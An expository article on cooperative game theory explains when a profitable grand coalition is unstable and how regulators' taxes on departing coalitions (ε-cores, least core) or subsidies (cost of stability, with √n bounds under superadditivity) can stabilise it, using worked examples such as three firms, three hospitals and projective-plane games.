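# Subsidies and taxes that stabilise coalitions in cooperative games

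## Why a profitable grand coalition can still fall apart

Cooperative game theory studies groups of players who can make binding agreements. It starts from what each group could earn by working together, and asks which groups will form and how their members can divide the proceeds. All the players together may earn more than they could in any other arrangement, yet however they share the money, some of them could do better by leaving as a group. An outside party that wants them to stay together, such as a government, can try to prevent this by subsidising the players on condition that they stay, taxing groups that break away, or both. Since the 1960s, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have studied how large these payments must be, who can finance them and when they fail.

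The standard model consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives, for every group S of players, the total value v(S) the group can earn without help from anyone else. The empty group earns nothing. Any group is called a coalition, and the group N of all players is called the grand coalition. In this model, value is transferable, meaning that the members of S can divide v(S) among themselves in any way they like, as they could with money. The outside party that pays subsidies or levies taxes is called the regulator.

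### Three firms in an industrial park

*Coordinating Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis* (Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with three firms, i, j and k, that can save money by using one another's waste as raw material. A firm on its own saves nothing. Firms i and j together save 4 units, j and k also save 4, i and k save 5, and all three together save 6.

This game is superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no common member never earn less by merging: v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T). Merging two single firms raises their total earnings from 0 to 4 or 5, and adding the third firm raises the total to 6. Since every merger raises total earnings, we might expect the three firms to end up together.

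The trouble starts when they divide the 6 units. With 2 each, firms i and k have 4 between them, and they could have 5 by leaving j out. Giving them more means giving j less, and then j has reason to look for a partner. To see that no division works, write xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ for the three payoffs. No pair wants to leave only if

xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ 4, xᵢ + xₖ ≥ 5, xⱼ + xₖ ≥ 4.

Each firm appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them gives 2(xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ) ≥ 13. The three firms would need 6.5 units in total, but they have only 6.

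The core of a game is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least what it could earn alone. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, credit the idea to Donald Gillies's 1953 thesis. A division in the core is stable because no coalition can improve on it by leaving. The core of the three-firm game is empty.

Breaking up does not settle matters either. Suppose i and k leave together and take 2.5 each. Firm j now earns nothing, so it can offer i a partnership in which i gets 3 of their 4 units and j keeps 1. That leaves k with nothing, and k can win j over with an even split of 2 each. Now i is the one left out, and it can offer k an even split of their 5 units, which puts everyone back where the sequence began. (This is only an illustration: the model has no account of who makes offers or in what order.)

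In a superadditive game, a profitable grand coalition can fall apart only with three or more players. With two players, the only alternative to cooperation is for each to work alone, so the core is non-empty exactly when the game is superadditive, as Dehez and Pacini note.

### Balanced weights

One test of whether the grand coalition can hold is to compare v(N) with the total the players would earn if they split into separate coalitions. If some split earned more than v(N), no division of v(N) could satisfy every coalition in that split. Wolansky (2015), in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games*, sets out this condition and points out that every superadditive game meets it, although the core may still be empty, as in a three-player game where each pair earns 3/4 and all three together earn 1. The three-firm game also meets the condition, since its best split, i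 with k and j alone, earns only 5.

The test does not detect the problem because the coalitions that cause it overlap. Firm i can threaten to leave with firm j or with firm k. It could not carry out both threats at once, but a division is stable only if neither pair would gain by leaving.

A more general test therefore has to allow for overlapping coalitions. Each coalition S gets a weight λ(S) of zero or more, and the weights are called balanced if, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. If each player has one unit of time, λ(S) can be thought of as the fraction of it that the members of S spend working together. An ordinary split into separate coalitions is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

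Olga Bondareva in 1963, and independently Lloyd Shapley in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967), found that this wider test is exact. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for every choice of balanced weights,

where the sum runs over all coalitions. A game that satisfies these inequalities is itself called balanced. For the three firms, put a weight of one half on each pair and zero on everything else. Every firm belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. The weighted total is ½·4 + ½·5 + ½·4 = 6.5, which exceeds 6, and the core is empty.

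To prove one direction, suppose that x is a division in the core, and write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. Then v(S) ≤ x(S) for every coalition S, so Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)x(S). In the right-hand sum, each player's payoff appears once for every coalition the player belongs to, multiplied by that coalition's weight. These weights add up to 1 for each player, so the sum is x(N), which equals v(N).

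The other direction uses linear programming, the theory of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The problem is to find the smallest total payoff x(N) that satisfies every coalition, meaning that x(S) ≥ v(S) for all S. Every such problem has a dual problem with the same optimal value, and here the dual is to maximise Σ λ(S)v(S) over all balanced weights. If that maximum is no more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition. For the three firms, both problems have the value 6.5, and the smallest total is reached with payoffs of 2.5 for i, 1.5 for j and 2.5 for k. Bondareva proved the theorem this way, while Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones, according to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025).

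There are infinitely many ways to choose balanced weights, but only finitely many need checking, namely those of the minimal balanced collections. A minimal balanced collection is a set of coalitions that can carry balanced weights but could not if any coalition were removed. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) recalls that each has only one possible set of weights and contains at most n coalitions. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) lists their general enumeration as an open problem.

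For three players the list comes to five inequalities. Four of them compare v(N) with ordinary splits, and superadditivity takes care of those. Only the one about overlapping pairs is left:

v(ij) + v(ik) + v(jk) ≤ 2v(ijk).

Shapley proved in 1967 that in a superadditive game with any number of players, it suffices to check collections in which every two coalitions share a member, a result later used in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018). To see why, take two coalitions with no common member and shift an equal amount of weight from both onto their union. Every player's weights still add up to 1, and by superadditivity the weighted total does not fall. Superadditivity therefore rules out all the threats that separate coalitions could carry out at the same time, but not those from overlapping coalitions.

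### Superadditive, balanced, convex

A third property, convexity, is easy to confuse with these two. A game is convex if v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) for all coalitions S and T, including those that overlap. Equivalently, a player's marginal contribution, the value the player adds by joining a coalition, never falls as the coalition grows, so the incentive to join does not weaken. The three-firm game is not convex, because firm j adds 4 units when it joins i alone but only 1 when it joins i and k, who already earn 5 without it.

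Convexity implies superadditivity and balancedness, and it also settles a question of fairness. The Shapley value is a rule that pays each player the average of the player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could arrive. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once:

- it divides exactly v(N);
- it pays equal amounts to players who contribute equally;
- it pays a player who adds the same amount to every coalition just that amount;
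- when two games are added together, each player's payoffs add up as well.

Three firms can arrive in six orders. Firm i contributes 0 in the two orders where it comes first, 4 when it joins j, 5 when it joins k, and 2 in each of the two orders where it comes last. These contributions total 13, so firm i receives the average, 13/6. Firm k also receives 13/6, and j receives 10/6. Together i and k receive 26/6, about 4.33, but could earn 5 by leaving. Each of the other two pairs receives 23/6, about 3.83, and could also earn more by leaving, since its members would get 4 together.

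This conflict between fairness and stability cannot arise in a convex game. Shapley showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the corners of its core. In a game that is balanced but not convex, the Shapley value may be unstable.

Holding the values of the pairs at 4, 5 and 4 while varying the value of the grand coalition shows that the properties do not always hold together. The game is superadditive once v(N) reaches 5.

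| v(N) | Core | Shapley value (i, j, k) | In the core? | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | empty | 13/6, 10/6, 13/6 | no | no |
| 6.5 | one division: 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 14/6, 11/6, 14/6 | no | no |
| 7 | many divisions | 2.5, 2, 2.5 | yes, just | no |
| 9 | many divisions | 19/6, 16/6, 19/6 | yes | yes, just |

While proving a theorem, Yazdanpanah and colleagues write that the Shapley value lies in the core of every balanced game. The second row is a counterexample. The theorem still holds because it concerns only two firms, and every superadditive two-player game is convex, so its Shapley value is in the core.

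A game can also be balanced without being superadditive. In an example from Dehez and Pacini, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 2 together, 1 and 3 earn 5, 2 and 3 earn 8, and all three earn 10. Players 1 and 2 earn one unit less as a pair than they do separately, but the grand coalition can still pay the three players 2, 4 and 4, so that no player or pair could earn more by leaving.

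To measure how common these cases are, Dehez and Pacini rescale all three-player superadditive games so that single players earn 0 and the grand coalition earns 1, then treat all possible values for the two-player coalitions as equally likely. Of the games with a non-empty core, 30% are convex and 64% have their Shapley value in the core. Their integrals imply that one superadditive game in six has an empty core. These shares depend on the assumption of equal likelihood, which there is no particular reason to expect in real industries, but they suggest that empty cores are not rare even with three players.

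### An electricity portfolio

In *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, Eriksen and Kazempour (2026) give a real case in which merging never hurts but convexity fails. They study an intermediary that offers electricity consumers fixed-price contracts for renewable power and handles the difference between forecast and actual use. Under the settlement rule they assume, a deviation costs money only when it worsens the whole power system's imbalance in that hour. Consumers who pool their deviations can cancel some of one another's errors.

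The players here share a cost c(S), so the inequalities are reversed. The game is subadditive instead of superadditive, meaning that merging coalitions never raises the total cost. The counterpart of convexity is concavity, which requires that a consumer never adds more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one. The game is not concave, as the following example shows. Suppose the power system is short of electricity. Coalition A is 2 MW short and pays for it, while a larger coalition B, which includes A, has 1 MW to spare and pays nothing. A new consumer with a surplus of 1 MW would halve A's shortfall and so lower its cost, but would not lower B's.

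The core is still non-empty. One stable rule charges each consumer for its own deviation at the price that applies to the whole portfolio in that hour. When the portfolio worsens the system's imbalance, a group that deviates in the same direction pays what it would pay alone, while a group that deviates in the opposite direction receives money it would not receive alone. In the remaining hours nobody pays. The argument depends on the portfolio being too small to move prices.

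For 19 Danish consumers in 2024, pooling cut the total imbalance cost by 10%, to about €180,000. Dividing this cost by the Shapley value was stable because no coalition could save money by leaving, though one would have lost only €3.20 by doing so. The game is not concave, so the Shapley value might not be stable on another year's data. A flat rate in proportion to consumption charged some consumers more than twice what they would have paid alone, and one coalition could have saved €32,486 by leaving. A better sharing rule than the flat rate is therefore enough to keep these consumers together without a subsidy or tax.

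### What a regulator can change

When the core is empty, no sharing rule can stabilise the grand coalition, so the values themselves have to change. Before spending money on this, a regulator should have a reason to prefer the grand coalition to other arrangements. Superadditivity is one such reason, because it means that the coalitions in any coalition structure (a division of the players into separate coalitions) can merge one after another without loss until only N is left. The grand coalition therefore earns at least as much as any coalition structure, which is why Bachrach and colleagues call its stability "particularly desirable". If the three firms break up, they can earn at most 5 in total, so at least one unit of value is lost. In a game that is not superadditive, another structure might earn more, and a payment that held everyone together could make the players as a whole worse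 off.

A regulator can satisfy the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities in two ways. It can raise the right-hand side, v(N), with a subsidy, or lower the left-hand side by taxing other coalitions if they form. Bachrach and colleagues model the subsidy as an amount Δ that the players receive only if the grand coalition forms, and that they can divide as they like. The tax procedure that Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose takes everything that a pair could earn in the three-firm game, although a tax of 1 on the pair ik alone would make an equal split stable. *On the closest balanced game* also changes the left-hand side, in a more abstract setting. It keeps v(N) fixed, because that is the amount the players have to share, and looks for the nearest balanced game by adjusting the values of the other coalitions.

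A successful subsidy costs the regulator money, because the grand coalition forms and collects it, whereas a tax on leaving costs and raises nothing if it works, because no firm leaves. But the regulator must have the power to collect the tax, and the firms must believe that it would.

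## Charging every coalition that leaves, 1966 to 1979

The simplest charge on leaving is the same for every coalition. It came from a market problem that Shapley and Shubik (1966) studied in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*. A trader might be happy with a car or a boat but have no use for half of each. Economists call such preferences nonconvex, and they can leave the core of a market empty. Shapley and Shubik showed that, with enough traders, the economy still has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset if leaving carries a small charge.

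A simple game shows why it helps to have many players. Suppose players can work only in pairs and each pair earns 1. If n is odd, one player has no partner, so the grand coalition earns (n − 1)/2. For every pair to receive at least 1, the players would need n/2 in total. The core is therefore empty for every odd n from 3 upwards, but the total shortfall is only 1/2, which is about 0.005 per player when there are 101 players.

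Shapley and Shubik relaxed the core in two ways. In the strong ε-core, a coalition that leaves loses a fixed amount ε, whatever its size. In the weak ε-core, it loses ε for each of its members. The value of the grand coalition does not change, so the players still divide exactly v(N). A division x belongs to the strong ε-core if

x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

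For the weak ε-core, the second condition becomes x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S|, where |S| is the number of members of S. "Strong" and "weak" describe how strict the condition on the division is, not the size of the charge. For the same ε, a coalition of five pays five times as much under the weak version as under the strong one, so more divisions are stable. When players share a cost, the charge is added to what a departing group would have to pay. Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023) write both definitions in that form in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*.

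### The smallest charge for the three firms

A large enough ε makes either set non-empty. The smallest such ε is the solution to a linear program that treats the payoffs and ε as unknowns and minimises ε subject to the conditions above. The divisions stable at that smallest charge form the least core, which is strong or weak depending on the type of charge.

For the three firms, the strong version requires xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 6 and

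xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ 4 − ε, xᵢ + xₖ ≥ 5 − ε, xⱼ + xₖ ≥ 4 − ε.

(Each firm must also receive at least −ε, but this does not affect the result.) Adding the three inequalities gives 12 ≥ 13 − 3ε, so ε is at least 1/3. When ε is 1/3, the pairs must receive exactly 11/3, 14/3 and 11/3. Subtracting each amount from 6 gives the payoff of the firm outside that pair, so the only stable division at this charge is 7/3 for i, 4/3 for j and 7/3 for k.

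If the charge is ε per member, a pair that leaves pays 2ε. Adding the conditions for the three pairs then gives 12 ≥ 13 − 6ε, so the smallest sufficient charge is 1/6 per member. A pair still pays 1/3 in total, so the division is the same.

The Bondareva–Shapley inequalities lead to the same numbers. With a weight of one half on each pair, the weighted total was 6.5, and it has to come down to 6. The three weights add up to 3/2, so a charge of ε per coalition lowers the total by 3ε/2, and ε must be 1/3. A charge per member lowers it by nε whatever the balanced weights, because each player's weights add up to 1. Here 3ε must equal one half, which gives 1/6. (Adding the same half unit to v(N) as a subsidy would also close the gap.)

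If the regulator wants the firms to share in some other way, it needs a higher charge, equal to the most that any coalition could gain by leaving. Under the Shapley value, i and k could gain 2/3, so the charge per coalition must be 2/3. Under an equal split, it must be 1.

### How far apart the two charges can be

The smallest weak charge is at most the smallest strong charge, which is at most n − 1 times the smallest weak charge. Bachrach and colleagues give short proofs of both bounds.

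If a division is stable when every departing coalition pays ε, it is also stable when every departing member pays ε, because a coalition has at least one member and so pays at least as much as before. The smallest weak (per-member) charge therefore cannot exceed the smallest strong (per-coalition) charge. Conversely, if a division is stable when every departing member pays ε, it is also stable when every departing coalition pays (n − 1)ε, because a departing coalition has at most n − 1 of the n players and so paid no more than that before. The smallest strong charge is therefore at most n − 1 times the smallest weak charge.

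The three firms are at the upper limit, since 1/3 is twice 1/6. The game of pairs is also at the limit, and the difference matters more there. Its players are identical, so we can consider an equal split, which gives each player (n − 1)/(2n). The coalitions that gain most by leaving are those that exclude a single player. They gain (n − 1)/(2n) in total, or 1/(2n) per member. With 101 players, the strong charge is about 0.495 and the weak one about 0.005. As the market grows, the charge per member shrinks towards zero while the charge per coalition approaches one half, so whether a large market is "almost" stable depends on which charge is used.

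At the other extreme, Bachrach and colleagues give a game in which every coalition earns 1. A single player has the most to gain by leaving, and both charges are (n − 1)/n. This game is not superadditive, because merging coalitions loses value. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with an empty core, the strong charge is at least √n times the weak one, so the two cannot be equal.

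### The geometry of the least core

Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977), in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, worked out how the strong ε-core and the least core relate to other proposals for dividing v(N). The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first published the study, but later authors usually cite the 1979 journal version.

For the three firms, all divisions of the 6 units lie in a plane, and each pair's condition cuts the plane along a straight line. A charge of 1 per coalition limits i and k to 3 units each and j to 2. The divisions that satisfy these limits form a triangle with corners (3, 2, 1), (3, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 3). Lowering the charge moves the three sides inwards at the same rate, until at 1/3 the triangle shrinks to a point. Because each ε-core contains those with lower charges, the least core is the intersection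 of all the non-empty ones, which is how *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* defines it.

The charge ε can also be negative, which makes it a bonus for leaving. If the three firms earned 7 together, the core would be non-empty and the smallest ε would be −1/3. The payoffs would be 8/3, 5/3 and 8/3, and every coalition would receive at least 1/3 more than it could earn alone. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019) points out that the least core of a balanced game is therefore part of the core. It is the part with the largest safety margin. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) uses it to find the most stable ways for energy communities to share their gains.

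The least core often contains many divisions. Suppose firms 1 and 2 earn 8 together, adding firm 3 raises the total to 10, and every other coalition earns nothing. The least core gives firm 3 one unit and lets firms 1 and 2 split the other 9 in any way that leaves each of them at least 1. The nucleolus, a rule that David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, selects a single division. Among the divisions that pay every player at least what the player could earn alone, it makes the largest gain any coalition could get by leaving as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In this example, it pays 4.5 each to firms 1 and 2 and 1 to firm 3.

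Maschler and colleagues showed that the nucleolus lies in the least core whenever the game is zero-monotonic, meaning that a player who joins a coalition adds at least what the player earns alone. Every superadditive game has this property. They also interpreted the nucleolus in terms of bargaining. In these games it belongs to the kernel, the set of divisions at which any two players' shares are midway between the outcomes that each could impose on the other with the help of its best allies. For the three firms, the best threat that i and k each have against the other is to leave with j. At payoffs of 7/3, 4/3 and 7/3, either pair would gain 1/3 by leaving, before the charge.

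Superadditivity also ensures that no division in the least core pays a player less than that player could earn alone. Without it, this can happen because the charge applies to single players as well. Bachrach and colleagues give an example in which player 1 earns 2 alone, player 2 earns nothing alone, and together they earn 1. The smallest charge is one half, which gives player 1 1.5 and requires player 2 to pay in 0.5.

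This cannot happen with the strong least core of a superadditive game. If a division in it paid some player p less than v({p}), p could gain by leaving alone. Any coalition without p would also gain more by taking p along, since p would add at least v({p}) and currently receives less. The one exception is the coalition of everyone except p, which would lose by leaving, because adding p restores the grand coalition, which gains nothing. The coalitions with the most to gain would therefore all contain p. Taking the same small amount from every other player and giving the total to p would increase what each coalition containing p receives, apart from N itself. The largest gain would then fall and a smaller charge would be enough, which is impossible because the charge was already the smallest possible.

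### A cost of leaving or a tax

In *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013) interpret ε either as a cost of leaving, so that a coalition leaves only for a substantial gain, or as a tax that an outside party imposes on coalitions that leave.

*Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs* counts the costs of forming a coalition among the frictions that motivated the study of approximate cores. Mochaourab and Jorswieck (2014), in *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels*, apply the idea to radio links that share a frequency band and can cooperate to limit interference. Links that break away bear the burden of searching for new partners. The weak ε-core applies if each departing link bears a fixed burden, and the strong ε-core applies if the departing links share one burden, so that each bears less in a larger group. (The definitions differ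 slightly from those above because links cannot transfer data rates to one another.) Without this burden, cooperation among all the links is stable once the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. With it, cooperation is also stable when the signal is very weak, presumably because regrouping then gains too little to outweigh the burden. They note that ε could equally be a reward for staying, but prefer to treat it as a burden on leaving because nobody in their model could provide the reward.

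If firms already face a cost for leaving, a regulator can set a lower tax. If breaking existing contracts would cost any pair of the three firms 0.4, the regulator needs no tax, as long as the three share the 6 units in roughly the right way. If it would cost 0.2, a tax of 0.14 is enough.

If ε is a tax, it raises no revenue when it keeps coalitions from leaving. With a tax of 1/3 and payoffs of 7/3, 4/3 and 7/3, i and k would have 14/3 after leaving and paying the tax, the same as they have now, so they stay and the regulator collects nothing. The regulator would collect revenue only if a coalition left, as i and k would under an equal split, because they would share 14/3 after tax instead of 4. A regulator therefore cannot count on the tax to finance anything else, such as a subsidy.

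Since nobody pays a tax that works, a heavy one costs the firms no more than a light one. The case for the smallest charge has to rest on something else. Zick and colleagues argue that a regulator should not tamper with a game more than it must. Another reason is that a heavy tax protects lopsided divisions. With a tax of 4, firm i could take all 6 units, because j and k would have nothing left after paying the tax on their 4. (A tax of exactly 1/3, on the other hand, leaves no room for error if the regulator has underestimated what a pair can earn.)

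Kwon and Yu's *Stabilization through Taxation in N-Person Games* (*Journal of Optimization Theory and Applications*, 1977) adds a tax system to games whose core is empty, to obtain a solution with the stability of the core. It gives several formulations, based on principles such as taxation in proportion to income and equity after tax. There is also a proportional variant of the ε-core, which takes the same share of every departing coalition's value. For the three firms, the smallest share that works is 1/13, so i and k would face a tax of 5/13 and each of the other pairs 4/13. The stable payoffs are then 30/13, 18/13 and 30/13, slightly less for i and k than under the flat charge.

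### A receiver that refuses to decode

A tax of this kind works only if someone can impose a loss on a coalition that leaves. Yerramalli, Jain and Mitra (2012), in *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels*, describe a case where a piece of equipment can impose this loss. Several transmitters, such as base stations owned by competing operators, send data to one mobile receiver. They can encode their signals jointly, and if coordination uses no resources, the total data rate is highest when all of them do. A coalition's value is the rate it achieves, and the transmitters can divide the total rate among themselves.

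The joint scheme's stability depends on how the receiver works. One common design decodes the signals one at a time and subtracts each from the mixture before decoding the next, so transmitters later in the order suffer less interference. If the order is fixed and the signals are strong, the core is generally empty.

Yerramalli and colleagues propose the least core as a remedy. The receiver penalises any group that leaves the joint scheme by refusing to decode signals sent above a certain rate, which lowers the group's value by the smallest ε that makes the scheme stable. Their example assumes that all the transmitters outside the group would then cooperate with one another, which matters because their signals interfere with the group's. The penalty destroys value instead of transferring it, since nobody receives the undecoded data. This makes no difference to stability, because the loss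 deters a group from leaving whether or not anyone else gains. It may matter to the receiver, which would lose data it wants by carrying out the threat.

Changing the decoding rule can make the penalty unnecessary. If the receiver divides its time between different decoding orders, no transmitter is always decoded first or last. Yerramalli and colleagues use an approximation for strong signals to show that the core is then non-empty.

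## The smallest outside subsidy, and how superadditivity limits it, 2009 to 2018

A regulator that cannot tax departing coalitions can still pay the players to stay together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest non-negative subsidy Δ to the grand coalition that makes the core non-empty, leaving the value of every other coalition unchanged.

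In 2018 Bachrach and colleagues combined the early results with sharper ones. They distinguish the additive cost of stability, Δ, from the multiplicative cost of stability, (v(N) + Δ)/v(N). Meir (2014), in *Mechanisms for Stability and Welfare*, prefers to call the multiplicative version the "required subsidy ratio".

The smallest subsidy comes from the linear program behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. When the core is empty, the smallest total payoff that satisfies every coalition exceeds v(N), and the excess is the subsidy. The dual program gives the same number as

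cost of stability = max Σ λ(S)v(S) − v(N),

where the maximum runs over all balanced weights. The three firms need 6.5 in total, so the subsidy is 0.5 and the ratio is 6.5/6, or 13/12.

Doubling the value of every coalition doubles the subsidy and leaves the ratio unchanged. Adding a positive constant to every value may or may not raise the subsidy. Two players who earn nothing alone and 1 together need no subsidy, and they still need none if every coalition earns 1 more. If every coalition instead earns 2 more, each player earns 2 alone and the pair earns 3, so the subsidy is 1.

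### Three hospitals and an X-ray machine

Bachrach and colleagues give the example of three private hospitals that want to buy an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve two hospitals. An advanced one costs $9 million, less than two standard machines, and can serve all three. But however the hospitals split the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and would save money by buying a standard machine for itself.

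In their example the mayor contributes $3 million and asks each of the three hospitals for $2 million, but half that subsidy, $1.5 million, would be enough. Each hospital would then pay $2.5 million, so each pair would pay $5 million, the price of a standard machine. A smaller subsidy would fail because no pair will pay more than that. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives $15 million, which counts each hospital twice, so the hospitals together will pay at most $7.5 million of the $9 million total.

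The same case can be treated as a game about savings. Each hospital would spend $5 million alone, so a pair saves $5 million by sharing and all three save $6 million. To satisfy every pair, the hospitals would need savings of $7.5 million, so the gap is again $1.5 million. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the two versions always call for the same subsidy, provided that no group costs more than its members would separately. The ratios differ, however. The hospitals can cover 5/6 of the cost, while the savings they need are 7.5/6, or 5/4, of the savings they have, and no general rule converts one ratio into the other.

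Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, give a formula for cases where only single players and groups of n − 1 can leave. If costs are subadditive and some subsidy is necessary, the smallest one is

c(N) − [Σ c(N∖j)]/(n − 1),

where N∖j means everyone except player j and the sum runs over all players. For the hospitals this is 9 − 15/2 = 1.5. With three players there are no other departures to consider, so the answer is exact. In a larger game, satisfying all the remaining coalitions may cost more.

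Besson Niebles and colleagues had in mind an association of farmers who share a vehicle to deliver to a common client. Many farmers believed they would be better off delivering alone, and some thought the association spent too much on collecting from certain members. These complaints correspond to the two kinds of departure in the formula, which needs only n + 1 costs rather than the cost of every coalition.

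### Why a large enough subsidy always works

Let M be the largest value that any coalition can earn. If every player receives M, every coalition receives at least M and cannot gain by leaving. A subsidy of nM − v(N) therefore stabilises any game, superadditive or not. Superadditivity affects how large the smallest stabilising subsidy must be.

This scheme would give each of the three firms 6 units, which requires a subsidy of 12 when 0.5 is enough. But it sets an upper limit for all monotone games, in which adding players never lowers a coalition's value. In these games, M equals v(N), so the ratio is at most n. The game in which every coalition earns 1 reaches this limit, because each player could earn 1 alone and so must receive at least 1.

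### From n to √n

Every superadditive game without negative values is monotone, and monotonicity alone limits the total payoff needed for stability to n times v(N) in a game with n players. Bachrach and colleagues proved in 2009 that superadditivity lowers this limit to √n times v(N). With 100 players, the limit falls from 100 times v(N) to 10 times.

The proof uses Shapley's result that, in a superadditive game, only collections in which every two coalitions share a member need checking. Shifting weight from disjoint coalitions onto their union leads to such a collection, provided that the process ends. To show that it does, choose from all the optimal balanced weights a set that makes Σ λ(S)|S|² as large as possible. If two disjoint coalitions S and T still had positive weight, moving an amount δ from each onto their union would raise this sum by 2δ|S||T|, which contradicts the choice.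 (The 2009 proof uses an ordering of the coalitions to the same end.)

Since no coalition earns more than v(N), the weighted total is at most v(N) times the sum of the weights. The remaining step is to show that the weights add up to at most √n.

Suppose first that some coalition T with positive weight has at most √n members. Every coalition with positive weight contains a member of T. For each member of T, the weights of the coalitions that contain that member add up to 1. Adding these |T| sums together counts every coalition with positive weight at least once, so the total weight is at most |T|, which is at most √n.

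If there is no such T, every coalition with positive weight has more than √n members. Adding λ(S)|S| over all coalitions gives n, because the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1. The total weight of all coalitions is therefore less than n/√n = √n.

For small games, checking the possible collections directly gives a tighter limit. With three players, the only intersecting collection that matters, apart from N itself, is the three pairs, each with weight one half. The ratio is therefore at most 3/2, rather than √3 (about 1.73). For the three firms, the ratio is only 13/12.

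### A seven-player game that nearly reaches the limit

To show how little room there is for improvement, Bachrach and colleagues use finite projective planes. These are arrangements of points and lines in which every two lines meet at exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line and three lines through each point. If the players are the points 1 to 7, the lines can be

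123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356.

A coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole line and 0 otherwise. Any two lines share a player, so two disjoint coalitions can never both earn 1, which makes the game superadditive.

The three players on each line must receive at least 1 between them. Adding these seven conditions counts every player three times, so 3x(N) ≥ 7 and the total payoff x(N) must be at least 7/3. Paying each player 1/3 is enough. The grand coalition earns only 1, so the regulator must add 4/3. The ratio of the required payoff to the grand coalition's earnings is about 2.33, below √7 ≈ 2.65.

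For any prime number q there is a projective plane with q² + q + 1 points and q + 1 points on each line. The same calculation gives a ratio of q + 1/(q + 1), which is always greater than √n − 1. When q is 11, there are 133 players, the ratio is about 11.08 and the limit is about 11.53.

A superadditive game with an empty core can also be cheap to stabilise. Suppose that seven players earn 1 if at least six of them cooperate and nothing otherwise. Paying each player 1/6 is stable and takes 7/6 in total, so a subsidy of 1/6 is enough. No seven-player monotone game with values of 0 and 1 can have a smaller positive subsidy. If one player were indispensable, giving that player everything would be stable, so an empty core means that any six players can earn 1 without the seventh. Each group of six must therefore receive at least 1, and adding these seven conditions gives 6x(N) ≥ 7, where x(N)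 is the total payment. Superadditivity thus rules out the largest subsidies but still leaves a regulator with a wide range of possible subsidies.

### Games where only size or weight counts

The projective-plane game needs a large subsidy because of its pattern of overlapping groups. Such patterns are impossible if a coalition's value depends only on its size, and the limit then falls below 2.

When a coalition's value depends only on its size, let vₖ be the value of a coalition with k members. In a game with n players, the smallest stable total is n times the largest value of vₖ/k. Paying each player this largest value is stable because no coalition can earn more per member. If the total were any lower, the average payoff would be less than vₖ/k for the k that maximises it, and the k lowest-paid players would together receive less than vₖ.

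Now suppose that the game is also superadditive, and consider the size k that gives the highest earnings per head. If k is more than half of n, then k ≥ (n + 1)/2. Since vₖ ≤ vₙ, the ratio is at most n/k, and therefore at most 2n/(n + 1). If k is at most half of n, then several separate coalitions of size k fit into N. Let m be the number that fit, which is at least 2. Superadditivity gives vₙ ≥ mvₖ, while n/k is less than m + 1, so the ratio is less than (m + 1)/m and hence less than 3/2. For three or more players, 2n/(n + 1) is at least 3/2, so it covers both cases. (Two players with a superadditive game need no subsidy.) The general limit is therefore

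2n/(n + 1) = 2 − 2/(n + 1).

Majority games reach this limit when n is odd. If 101 players earn 1 whenever more than half of them cooperate, each must receive 1/51, and the ratio is 101/51, or about 1.98. The ratio is much lower in the game where players can work only in pairs, although it has the same symmetry. With 101 players, the grand coalition earns 50 and needs 50.5 to be stable, a ratio of 1.01.

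In a weighted voting game, players can have different weights, and a coalition earns 1 if its total weight reaches a quota q and 0 otherwise. Such a game is superadditive exactly when every two winning coalitions share a member. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the ratio is always below 2 in superadditive weighted voting games.

Payments that achieve this can be built from the lightest winning coalition S and any member j with positive weight. Every player except j receives their weight divided by q, and j receives whatever brings the total for S to exactly 1. A winning coalition without j receives its weight divided by q, which is at least 1. A winning coalition with j is at least as heavy as S, so it also receives at least 1. The players outside S cannot form a winning coalition, because every winning coalition shares a member with S. Their combined weight is therefore below q, so they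 receive less than 1 between them, and the total paid to all players is less than 2.

So no choice of weights and quota can reproduce the seven-player projective-plane game, whose ratio is 7/3. Bachrach and colleagues conjecture that, among superadditive weighted voting games, equal weights are the worst case, which would lower the limit to 2 − 2/(n + 1).

| Type of game | Limit on the ratio | Limit for 7 players | An expensive 7-player example |
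|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | n | 7 | every coalition earns 1: ratio 7 |
| Superadditive | √n | about 2.65 | projective plane: ratio 7/3 |
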